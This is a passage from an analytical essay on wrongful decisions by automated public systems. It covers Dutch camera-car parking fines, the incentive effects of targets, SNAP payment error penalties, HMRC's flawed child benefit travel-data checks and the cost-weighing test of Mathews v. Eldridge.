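The false positive rate is so low because most parked cars have a permit or a ticket. Each extra scan of a car whose driver has paid lowers the rate slightly, even if the number of wrong fines stays the same. The false discovery rate can also rise when enforcement succeeds. Suppose more drivers start to pay, so that correct fines fall from nine to four per 1,000 scans while the two wrong ones remain. The false positive rate is still 0.2%, but now a third of the fines are wrong. This is no argument against getting people to pay, since the number of wrongly fined drivers hasn't changed. But a municipality can reach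 its target for the payment rate while the fines it sends become less reliable.

The regulator found that municipalities often treat the accuracy of number plate recognition as the accuracy of the whole process. Software that reads a removal van's plate correctly still cannot detect whether the crew is unloading.

### What counts as a wrong fine

The calculation so far is too simple because it treats every upheld objection as an error by the municipality. The public broadcaster NOS asked the four largest cities about objections. As the magazine LINDA. reported, Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75%, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. These percentages don't show whether The Hague makes fewer errors among the fines people contest, has a stricter policy or reviews objections less well.

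Amsterdam, at least, may cancel a parking fine if the driver paid but entered the wrong number plate, or did not realise that the street was divided between two parking zones. Such a fine can be legally correct but still unfair to someone who tried to pay.

The outcome of an objection can depend heavily on local policy, as a case from Zwolle shows. A man with two cars and a resident's permit got fines of €81 on 25 and 26 September 2025 because the camera car found one of his cars without a valid right to park. The court held that the permit holder must activate the correct number plate himself, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026). A more lenient city might have upheld an objection over a similar mistake.

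Loading and unloading causes similar disputes. In September 2026 the MP Schilder asked ministers about a court ruling that hazard lights do not excuse a driver from paying while quickly picking something up, and suggested that such enforcement was inhumane (*Vragen van het lid Schilder*, 2026). A fine that follows the current rule isn't a software error, though politicians may well want a more generous rule.

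Allowing for leniency lowers the estimate considerably. If a third of the 375,000 upheld objections were upheld out of leniency, objections corrected 250,000 errors. The share of wrong fines would then be 12.5% if half of the people wrongly fined object successfully, and about 8% if four in five do. Reviewers may also reject objections that should have succeeded, which would make the estimate too low. To separate leniency from error, municipalities would have to record why they cancelled each fine, with different codes for a misread plate, a missed disabled parking card, a fault in the register and leniency.

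### Are camera cars worse than officers on foot?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contradicts itself on whether camera cars have led to more wrong fines than enforcement without them. In its chapter on the scale of camera enforcement, it writes that it cannot tell because the municipalities' data are incomplete. In its conclusion, it states that the share of wrong fines is rising sharply because of the cars.

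The data support the earlier, more cautious statement. The *number* of wrong fines has probably grown, since a camera car checks far more cars than a person can. But the share of fines that are wrong grows only if wrong fines increase faster than correct ones. The newspaper reports listed in the study include a headline from Delft that wrong fines had tripled and one from Alphen aan den Rijn that all fines had tripled. If both happened in the same city, the share of wrong fines would not change.

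It is still plausible that the share has risen, because an officer in an office has less information than one beside the car. To test this fairly, researchers could take flagged cars from the same streets and hours, send some to an office and others to an officer on the spot, and have a sample of the fines from each group checked independently. Comparing the municipalities' current success rates would not answer the question, because municipalities differ in how lenient they are and in who objects.

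### Late letters and stacked fines

An officer on foot used to leave the fine under the windscreen wiper, so the driver found it the same day. A fine from a camera car arrives days later by post or online, and the car may pass again before then. One resident told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality did not save the change properly. The resident quickly received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. Each fine required its own objection, although one mistake had caused them all.

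The letter imposing the fine tells drivers little about how to respond. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the nine municipalities, none mentioned the camera car in the letter, though one large city planned to. Only one told people that they could see the photos if they objected. Someone fined in a town they have never visited, perhaps because the software misread another car's dented plate, would need those photos. The regulator suggests that the letter give the place and time, how the system established that nobody had paid, what the officer did and the reason for the fine.

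Some municipalities send fines only through MijnOverheid, the government's online mailbox. NOS reported in August 2025 that people who got their fines only this way received payment reminders twice as often. The National Ombudsman has asked municipalities to always send parking fines by post.

Payment deadlines are short as well. In the study they ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine. The 14-day minimum comes from a 1990 tax collection law. Its drafters first proposed ten days, which MPs found very short even though they expected such bills to go mainly to businesses. In January 2025, only two of the nine municipalities let drivers who objected wait for a decision before paying. A few of the other seven changed this during 2025.

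One large city with a 14-day deadline may clamp a car once its owner has more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay them all, plus €158 for the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. If the owner doesn't pay in time, the city tows the car for another €461. The regulator calculates that five fines in one day could grow to about €1,000 within three weeks, although the clamp requires a sixth fine, which would come only if the car stayed there until the next day.

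### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses further fines until someone has looked at the case. The nine municipalities gave the regulator very different answers about their circuit breakers in January 2025.

| Municipality | Days to pay | Does an objection suspend payment? | Limit or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 17 | Yes | At most 3 fines in two weeks, then an investigation |
| Large city | 14 | No | At most 1 in 24 hours in the same place and 5 a day; early warning for permit holders with 3 in one week, 5 in two weeks or 10 in four weeks |
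| City | 30 | No | None, though the officer can see the car's history |
| City | 25 | No | Unclear; staff use their judgment, without a fixed number |
| City | 30 | Yes | None; instructions for staff in preparation |
| City | Unknown | No | At most 1 a day |
| City | Unknown | No | Alert from the third fine, after which staff follow a set procedure |
| City | 25 | No | At most 1 in 24 hours in the same place, then none for three days; after that, daily fines are possible while officers contact the owner |
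| Mid-sized municipality | Unknown | No | None; the driver has to get in touch |

The details of a municipality's limit on fines matter more than whether it has one. If the limit is three fines in two weeks, a driver owes about €236 before someone investigates. If the only limit is five a day, the driver could get 15 fines in less than three days and owe nearly €1,200. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sensibly recommends that a municipality first decide the largest debt it is prepared to cause by mistake, then set the limit to match.

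Contacting the driver after the third fine seems better than capping the number per day. A daily cap makes the debt grow more slowly, but someone with an incorrectly recorded permit will still get another fine the next day. A phone call may reveal the cause. It also helps people who broke the rules without knowing it, such as a new resident who hasn't understood the permit zones.

Brief outages of the parking register need a different safeguard, because they can make a driver who has paid look like one who hasn't. Contractors can check the flagged plates again at night, when the register should be up to date, and drop the cases where a payment has appeared. This prevents the first wrong fine as well as later ones, but it doesn't help a driver whose disabled parking card isn't in the register at all.

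### What contractors have to report

Municipalities can learn about such faults from their contractors, but only if they ask for the right figures. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives a sample list of 21 items that a contractor might have to report. These include the camera car's average speed, the hours it spent scanning, scans per hour, the payment rate, the number of fines and how many of those an officer issued remotely. The list does not include the number of objections, the number upheld or the share of fines that turned out to be wrong.

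It does include a question about how many cars an officer followed up without issuing a fine, which gives some idea of how many false positives were caught in time. But it also includes one about how many follow-ups the contractor needed to produce one fine. That ratio gets worse whenever an officer goes to the street, finds someone unloading a car and rightly doesn't fine them. A municipality that judged its contractor by this figure would be treating a useful check as wasted effort.

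This is only an example, and some municipalities do keep track of cancelled fines. One of the nine receives an overview of fines and cancellations every month or two, and another has had an internal audit of its objection process. Still, only one told the regulator that it had audited its use of camera cars both internally and externally. The regulator also found too little about values such as transparency and accessibility in the several sets of tender requirements it read. It concludes that some mistakes recurred for years in the same form, despite repeated objections.

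### How municipalities and the government responded

Before the study appeared, Amsterdam had responded to the complaint that its fines lacked human judgment. A spokesperson told NOS, as reported by LINDA., that staff check the photos of every car whose parking seems unpaid and that an officer goes to the car if they are in doubt. This is better than deciding every case from the office, but it helps only when the person checking the photos has a doubt, and a photo of an ordinary parked car doesn't show that its owner is about to come back with a wheelchair.

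In answer to a freedom of information request made in March 2025, The Hague said that a data protection impact assessment for its parking fines did not yet exist, according to Gemeente Den Haag's *Besluit op het Woo verzoek 320736*. The regulator says a municipality generally needs such an assessment before it starts using camera cars. But the regulator's annex records an assessment for a large city that introduced the cars in 2016, and The Hague is the only one of the four largest cities that started in that year. The city's answer and the annex may refer to different documents.

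The regulator also wanted municipalities to describe their camera cars in the national algorithm register. In December 2025, a year after it had written to them about the cars, more than half of the municipalities in its study still hadn't done so. It announced that it would check every municipality on 1 July 2026. Breda has used a camera car since January 2020, but the regulator had found no registration date for it. Breda's Algorithm Register entry, *Scanauto*, was last edited on 30 June 2026. The register shows that other municipalities edited theirs on 9 and 23 June. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect, though the entries may have been created earlier. The regulator does not appear to have published the results of its check.

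Registration will not help individual drivers much. The entries describe the system in general terms, and municipalities classify it differently. Breda lists its camera car under "impactful algorithms", and Apeldoorn lists its own under "other algorithms". The regulator considers the system impactful under the register's definition because it leads to fines.

The national government declined to intervene. On 9 April 2026, the day the newspaper AD reported the estimate of half a million wrong fines, Schilder sent ministers 13 questions, including whether people should receive compensation. Two months later, the interior minister replied in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder* (Heerma, 2026) that parking enforcement was up to municipalities and that he had no authority that would justify calling them to account. He had no figures on their income from fines before and after they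 introduced camera cars. He also accepted that human checks do not guarantee correct decisions.

There is a constitutional argument for his restraint, because municipalities levy this tax in their own right. But he overstates slightly when he says the national government is not involved. His officials had pointed out in a memo, *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), that municipalities rely on a database run by the national vehicle authority. If that database is wrong or unavailable, a municipality cannot solve the problem alone.

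On compensation, Heerma answered that a municipality or court cancels a wrong fine after an objection or appeal, and the driver gets back any money already paid. This remedy does not help drivers who paid a wrong fine without objecting.

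## How targets can discourage correction: theory and the UK child benefit case

When a Dutch municipality judges its parking contractor by the number of follow-ups per fine, the contractor's figure worsens every time an officer rightly decides not to fine a driver. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs consist of several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. If an employer increases the reward for a measured task, people put more effort into it and less into the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will probably spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity and clear thinking.

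### When managers reward only one of two tasks

A small version of their model shows what happens to checking. A benefits officer divides her effort between stopping claims (m), which her managers count, and checking whether the flags are right (c), which they don't. She gets a reward b for each unit of counted work, and she values careful checking at v per unit for its own sake. Her effort costs her ½m² + ½c² + kmc, where k, between 0 and 1, says how much harder each task becomes when she is also doing the other. The amount of checking that suits her best is then:

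**Checking = (v − k × b) ÷ (1 − k²)**

If v is 1 and k is 0.5, a reward of 1 leads her to do 0.67 units of checking. If the reward doubles to 2, she does no checking, although she cares about accuracy as much as before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured task matters enough, an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.

The theory needs care when applied to public authorities, which seldom pay officials for each claim stopped. A target therefore has to work through budgets, promotions and what managers ask about in meetings. A target will discourage checking only if the tasks compete with each other. If k is 0, the officer checks just as much whatever the reward. Sometimes one piece of work serves both purposes. For example, checking a flag before stopping a benefit protects the claimant and spares the authority a pointless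 enquiry.

### What savings, speed and volume leave out

Under a savings target, a wrongly stopped benefit counts as a saving unless the claimant gets it back. Finding an underpayment doesn't count towards the target, since correcting it costs money. Forecasts add to the pressure to save because the authority has promised savings before it knows how many claims are wrong, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

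Whether a speed target helps or harms residents depends largely on what the authority times. A target for closing cases doesn't measure whether the decisions were right, and the quickest case to close is often one in which the claimant has missed a deadline. An officer who rings Ruth Dobbs's supposed employer takes longer to close her case than one who doesn't. But a time limit for restoring a wrongly stopped payment would encourage correction.

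Volume targets count fines, reviews or enquiries, and a wrong fine adds as much to the total as a correct one. They can also make the average decision worse. An authority that starts with its strongest flags will have to work further down the list to open 3,000 enquiries than to open 1,000, and the weaker flags will more often be false positives.

A target for reducing errors requires someone to decide which errors count. The Department for Work and Pensions' 80% measure was meant to reflect good first decisions, but careless reviews could also raise it. American food assistance has a much better measure, though it still omits one kind of error.

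### The error rate in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food. The states decide who qualifies and how much they get, while the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Reviewers regularly recheck a sample of recipient households. The payment error rate is the sum of the states' overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits issued.

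The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, put the national rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 (USDA, 2026). Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33. Counting both makes the rate fairer than a savings target, because underpaying a family also raises a state's rate.

However, the sample doesn't include families that get nothing. If a state wrongly refuses or ends a family's benefits, the mistake falls under a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate. For that measure, reviewers check refusals, suspensions and terminations.

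Congress has now attached a large financial penalty to the first measure, the payment error rate. Under the budget law of July 2025, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from 1 October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) lists the penalty bands and the number of states in each, based on their 2025 rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States, on 2025 rates |
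|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | None for at least a year | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

A state can use its 2026 rate instead if that is lower. The delay in the last row is odd, because it helps the states with the most errors. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may owe about $100 million in the first year, while Alaska, at 23.15%, will owe nothing. These figures come from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the rule.

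A hypothetical example shows how the rule could discourage access. A state issues $100 million of benefits a year, including $10 million in overpayments, so its error rate is 10% and it owes $15 million. Households with irregular earnings receive $10 million of the benefits and account for $4 million of the overpayments. The state starts asking these households for payslips every month, and half of them drop out, which halves the group's benefits and overpayments. The state now issues $95 million, including $8 million in overpayments. Its error rate falls to 8.4% and its bill to $9.5 million.

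The state has saved $5.5 million. It pays out $5 million less, but $3 million of that would have been correct payments. The families who dropped out don't count towards the payment error rate. They may not count as errors in the other measure either, because a state that closes a case over missing paperwork has usually followed its rules.

Real states have better options, and many seem to be using them. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports a survey of state agencies by their own association, in which most were analysing the causes of their errors and many planned to hire staff to reduce them. The mistakes seemed to come about equally from recipients and administrators. Some states could leave the programme, and Brookings notes that Alabama has publicly raised the possibility. The same law also makes hiring more expensive for states by cutting the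 federal share of their administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026.

CBPP reports that some states have also made it harder for eligible people to get benefits, and that participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million since the law passed. The error rate can't explain all of this, because the law also extended work requirements and removed many immigrants' eligibility. Nobody has yet separated the effects. The 2025 error rates can't settle the question, because they mostly reflect how states operated before the law, as APHSA (2026), the state agencies' association, pointed out. A rise in wrongful refusals in the states with the most to lose would be much better evidence of the error rate's effect.

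There is a reasonable case for making states pay something, since they make the decisions and someone else has been paying for most of their mistakes. But if Congress wants accurate decisions, it makes little sense to charge states for wrong payments and not for wrong refusals. The rule covers all eligibility work, whether a caseworker or software made the error, so it is better evidence about targets than about automation.

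### The child benefit pilot

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax office, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It can receive a claim for a newborn and hear nothing more until the child is 16. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't tell HMRC, and the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

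HMRC therefore decided to look for emigrants in travel data held by the Home Office. The main account of what happened is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (June 2026). The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residency by themselves. Airlines submit passengers' details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip at the last minute can still appear to have left the country.

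In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with flight records and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then looked for evidence of continuing work in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and removed another 527. HMRC stopped paying the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

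It found 2,245 of them ineligible, which was 61% of the people it contacted, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and projected gross savings of £366 million over five years. Including some smaller checks, it expected a return of about 14:1, while the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually ask for at least 3:1.

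This was a good result by HMRC's measures, which were about money and detection. A return on investment compares the fraud and error prevented with what the authority spends. It leaves out the 1,411 eligible people whose payments HMRC stopped, and the time they spent proving that they hadn't moved. HMRC's impact assessment described the extra work for such people as a small administrative burden. HMRC also became more confident, because of the 61%, that it was right to stop payments before asking questions.

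### What changed before the rollout

HMRC assumed that it would find 20,475 ineligible claims in 2025-26 and save £128 million. At the pilot's success rate, that meant opening about 33,600 enquiries in a year, nine times as many as in the pilot.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing. They weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Judging from payroll records whether someone works in Britain takes some skill, because a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer. At a workshop in May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for beginners and moved it to the end of the process. From then on, HMRC would stop the payments of people whose jobs were visible in its own records.

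The workshop also changed the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. HMRC needed more information about rights under the Brexit agreement, which only some of these people had, but it sent the longer form to all of them. The letter grew from six pages to 14 and contained 73 questions. Nobody tested it on claimants or consulted HMRC's customer service specialists. HMRC believes most people in the rollout received this version but could not tell the auditors how many.

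In a third change, the Home Office accidentally matched claims against five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Because of the longer period, HMRC questioned some parents about absences that had ended before their child was born.

HMRC began opening enquiries in August 2025, at a few hundred a week, and sped up in mid-September. By the end of October it had stopped the payments of 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Claimants in Northern Ireland did especially badly. Many flew out from a British airport and came home through Dublin and across the land border, which left no record of their return. HMRC investigated 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) turned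 out to be eligible.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since its staff suspended each payment manually. That distinction matters little here, because a new member of staff who had a travel match and no payroll check was relying mainly on the software's output.

### How many payments HMRC stopped wrongly

The published counts are confusing, and the best-known one was wrong. On 13 January, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that 17,048 claimants, or 71%, had been eligible (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported the figure as the number of people whose payments had resumed.

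In March, Marks corrected the figure. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had assessed but never opened. Marks gave monthly figures in a letter to MPs of 2 September 2026, in which the number confirmed as eligible at the end of December is 12,800.

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
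|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 (71%) | 1,109 (5%) | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 (4%) | 10,000 |
| April 2026, in the audit | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 100 |

The 71% and the audit's 59% therefore measure the same thing, but the 71% came from a faulty count and the 59% from a later, sounder one. The 5% was never a good guide to the final result, because cases in which people didn't reply took longest to close. Marks told MPs at the time that the ineligible share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, and it did. HMRC counted about 9,500 ineligible claims for April, some 500 more than the audit did. Most of the difference comes from 507 people who had asked for a reconsideration, whom the auditors treated as undecided.

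On the latest figures, about 14,400 of the roughly 23,000 families whose child benefit HMRC stopped were eligible for it. Some press reports, such as the Morning Star's, gave the full 23,000 as the number wrongly cut off.

Some of the 9,300 ineligible people may have been eligible too. HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't respond, and as it closed these cases, the number of ineligible claims rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. A lack of response is some evidence that a person has emigrated, since the letter went to a British address, but some people don't respond because they missed a letter or gave up on a form with 73 questions. The Detail reports that about 14% of the findings of ineligibility in the pilot were overturned on appeal, and reconsiderations have already reduced the rollout's total slightly.

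### Why the success rate fell

The auditors compared the two stages by counting everyone HMRC investigated, including people the payroll check cleared. On that basis, 54% were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout.

The missing check can't be the direct cause of the difference. Moving it from the beginning to the end doesn't affect the percentages, because those for both stages include the people it removed. HMRC thinks the fall came from a later decision to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass. The longer period of travel data may also have brought in weaker matches.

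HMRC cleared 5,327 people when it ran a simpler version of the payroll check in the autumn. Most of them would probably have kept their money if HMRC had run the check first instead of moving it. HMRC cleared the other 8,829 eligible people in the audit's count in other ways. Many of them may have been self-employed or out of work, and the payroll check would not have helped them. HMRC could have spared them the loss of income only by asking for evidence before it stopped paying.

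### What HMRC could and could not measure

During the rollout HMRC tracked the number of eligible and ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience, but it did count their telephone calls. These rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, and at about that point HMRC realised it had to act. Yet the following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. HMRC did not see the problem in its complaints data because it looked at complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, and a few thousand families are hard to notice among 6.9 million.

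HMRC could not say afterwards how long, on average, eligible people had waited to get their money back. It had completed 76% of their cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so roughly 1,000 families waited into the new year. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by payroll checks from those who had sent in proof (Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026)), though the audit later gave a figure for the checks. The National Audit Office linked the limited evidence on claimants' experience to performance measures that concentrated on compliance, and recommended that HMRC monitor both compliance and claimants' experience.

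The savings were much better documented. HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million gross, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the year. It had expected to save about £6,250 per ineligible claim and saved about £6,300, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible people. Each reconsideration that a family wins should therefore reduce the estimate by about £6,300.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. Only about one eligible claimant in 280 received anything beyond the backdated benefit. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the small total and the low number of complaints. This is weak evidence that people suffered little harm. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and most compensation followed a complaint, so the total partly reflects who was prepared to complain.

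HMRC first understated and then overstated how many people's child benefit it had wrongly suspended. In a statement reproduced by Revenuebenefits in November 2025, it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", which was wrong. Two months later, it told MPs that it had made far more wrongful suspensions than it actually had. Poor records seem a likelier explanation than spin, because an authority trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to have made the second mistake.

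### HMRC's response and the second rollout

HMRC was right to look for these claims. It found about 9,300 people it had been overpaying, most of whom would probably have kept receiving money for years. The auditors said the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods.

It also changed course fairly quickly, whereas governments have often taken years to do as much. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, restored thousands of payments automatically and set up a dedicated telephone team. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

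The second rollout began in March 2026, with the payroll check restored as the first step. Claimants now get a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments, then another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. They have to send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and the first form has no more than 18 questions. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

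HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and others telephoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This may reflect better selection, but it is too early to tell. In the first rollout, the eligible cases closed first, and the ineligible share was only 8% at the end of December.

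Payroll records still don't cover the self-employed, and advisers told HMRC that a month is a short time to reply when its letters can take weeks to arrive. But an eligible family that replies in time now keeps receiving child benefit during the enquiry, which is probably the most valuable change.

### Targets and weak governance

The audit does not show that anyone moved the payroll check to reach a savings target. HMRC attributed the move to a shortage of experienced staff, though Marks had earlier told MPs only that the aim was to streamline the process. HMRC also tracked the share of enquiries that found fraud or error, and in the pilot the check had raised that share from 54% to 61% by removing people with jobs before anyone contacted them. The measured and unmeasured tasks did not compete here, so a manager who cared only about that figure would have kept the check where it was.

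Weak governance explains the decision better. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the work and that no committee had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. Staff at the workshop believed they had the authority to make the changes themselves, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The government board that oversees this kind of data sharing recommended the wider rollout after seeing the pilot's results. It didn't know that HMRC had already decided in May to move the main safeguard, because HMRC thought its internal process was outside the board's remit. An official in charge of the work could have insisted on waiting for the experienced staff without changing any target.

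Targets may have made it harder for HMRC to wait. It had won extra money for staff based on the pilot, and had assumed savings that required thousands of enquiries in the first year. The auditors don't say that this pressure affected the timing, so that link is a plausible guess. They have stronger evidence that HMRC failed to notice how long eligible families waited for their money. Its measures would have been much the same whether a family waited two weeks or ten.

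The savings forecast influenced what HMRC did next. In his letter of September 2026, Marks told MPs that the savings would probably fall short of the £350 million expected in the 2024 budget, and that HMRC was working with the Home Office to revise the process and recover some of the shortfall. One proposal was to search a longer period of travel data. In the first rollout, a longer period had led HMRC to question parents about trips they took before their child was born. Marks promised safeguards this time, including one to exclude absences from before the benefit began.

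## When cost is accepted as a reason not to correct

HMRC moved its payroll check because it was short of experienced staff, and thousands of eligible families went without child benefit for weeks. Authorities that drop a safeguard or leave a known fault in place often say that doing better would cost too much or disrupt a system that handles millions of cases. These arguments will keep coming up. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks authorities are unlikely to give up automated systems, because public money is short and software decides more cheaply than people. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but American, English and European judges test them in different ways.

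### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how much procedure the government owes people before it stops a disability benefit. George Eldridge had received the benefit since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency told him that he no longer seemed to be disabled, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough evidence and had described his back condition wrongly. His payments ended after July. He could still have asked for a reconsideration and then a hearing, with full back pay if he won. Instead he sued, arguing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

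Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost.

Eldridge's private interest was in having an income while he waited for a decision, since he would get all the withheld benefits if he won. Disability benefit did not depend on a person's means, so the Court thought he probably needed it less than a welfare recipient would. It accepted that the wait could be hard, because a final decision took more than a year and someone too ill to work could hardly find a temporary job. In 1965 half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash, stocks and bonds.

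On the risk of error, the Court reasoned that disability decisions rest mostly on written medical reports. Welfare decisions more often depend on whether an official believes the claimant, so a hearing adds more in those cases. Groups supporting Eldridge noted that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government preferred 3.3%, the reversal rate across all refusals, which excluded mistakes corrected at reconsideration. The Court treated neither figure as decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence at every stage.

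The government's interest was in avoiding the cost of more hearings and of paying ineligible people until their hearings took place. The Court expected most people to ask for a hearing if the money continued in the meantime, and it doubted that the government would recover much afterwards. The two sides gave very different estimates of the extra cost, and the Court did not choose between them, saying only that it "would not be insubstantial". The Court also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures were fair.

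The government therefore won without proving a figure. Ruth Dobbs would have a better case than Eldridge on the first two factors, because her benefit depends on her low income and the dispute is about whether she ever worked for a particular firm. She also needs only a phone call to that firm, which is much cheaper than a hearing.

### What an extra check costs

Suppose a welfare authority stops 10,000 benefits a year, each worth £100 a week, and 15% of the stoppages are wrong. Phoning the claimant's employer first would cost £30 in staff time per case and prevent 60% of the wrongful stoppages. The calls would cost £300,000 a year and prevent 900 people from wrongly losing their benefits.

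**Cost per wrongful stoppage prevented = cost of one check ÷ (share of stoppages that are wrong × share of those that the check prevents)**

The calls cost £30 ÷ (0.15 × 0.6), or £333, for each wrongful stoppage prevented. They also take time. If they delay every stoppage by a week, the authority pays another £850,000 to the 8,500 people who were not entitled to it. If it recovers none of this, the cost of preventing each wrongful stoppage rises to £1,278. The Supreme Court was right to worry about such payments, which in this example cost nearly three times as much as the calls.

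| Share of stoppages that are wrong | Wrongful stoppages prevented | Cost of each, calls only | Cost of each, with a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 180 | £1,667 | £7,056 |
| 15% | 900 | £333 | £1,278 |
| 30% | 1,800 | £167 | £556 |

Whether the calls are too expensive depends heavily on the share of stoppages that are wrong, so an authority cannot justify saying that they are if it has never checked a sample of stoppages.

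Whether the cost is too high also depends on what happens to the people the authority wrongs. If they all get their money back after 12 weeks, their financial loss is mostly overdraft fees and late-payment charges, perhaps £100 each, and £1,278 looks like a lot to pay to prevent it. But if half of them never object, those people lose £5,200 a year each, which makes the average loss at least £2,600. The unclaimed money legally belongs to the claimants, so an authority should not be able to count it as an advantage of leaving out the check, although an economist might answer that the public keeps the money and so is no worse off as a whole.

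### Dignity and equality

Some harms don't fit into this calculation. The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the Court for concentrating on technique at the expense of the values that due process reflects, including dignity. On this view, officials should hear Ruth before they act on a false account of her life, even if hearing people first didn't reduce the number of errors.

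Another is equality. A procedure can be accurate on average and still fail the same people repeatedly. In the example, the calls miss 600 wrongful stoppages. Even if most of these affected casual workers whose employers don't answer the phone, the cost per stoppage prevented would be the same.

The Supreme Court answered arguments for more procedure by writing that the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". In the example, the £1.15 million spent on calls and delay would pay 221 people their full benefit for a year. This argument is serious, but it is strongest when procedure and benefits share one budget. In Britain the Treasury controls departments' running costs separately from most benefit spending, and the welfare department has to pay everyone who qualifies. Dropping a check frees staff for other work, which could be answering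 claimants' calls or opening more reviews, but it doesn't raise anyone's benefit.

An authority that wants to respect people's dignity must still decide how much procedure is enough, whether a letter, a phone call or a full hearing, and it can reasonably consider cost. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) quotes a speech in which the Australian judge James Allsop included workable efficiency, equality and individual dignity among the values of public law. One way to respect all three is to set a minimum that applies whatever it costs, such as telling people what they are accused of and considering their answer before stopping money they live on. Authorities could then weigh the cost of anything beyond that.

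### Johnson's two paydays

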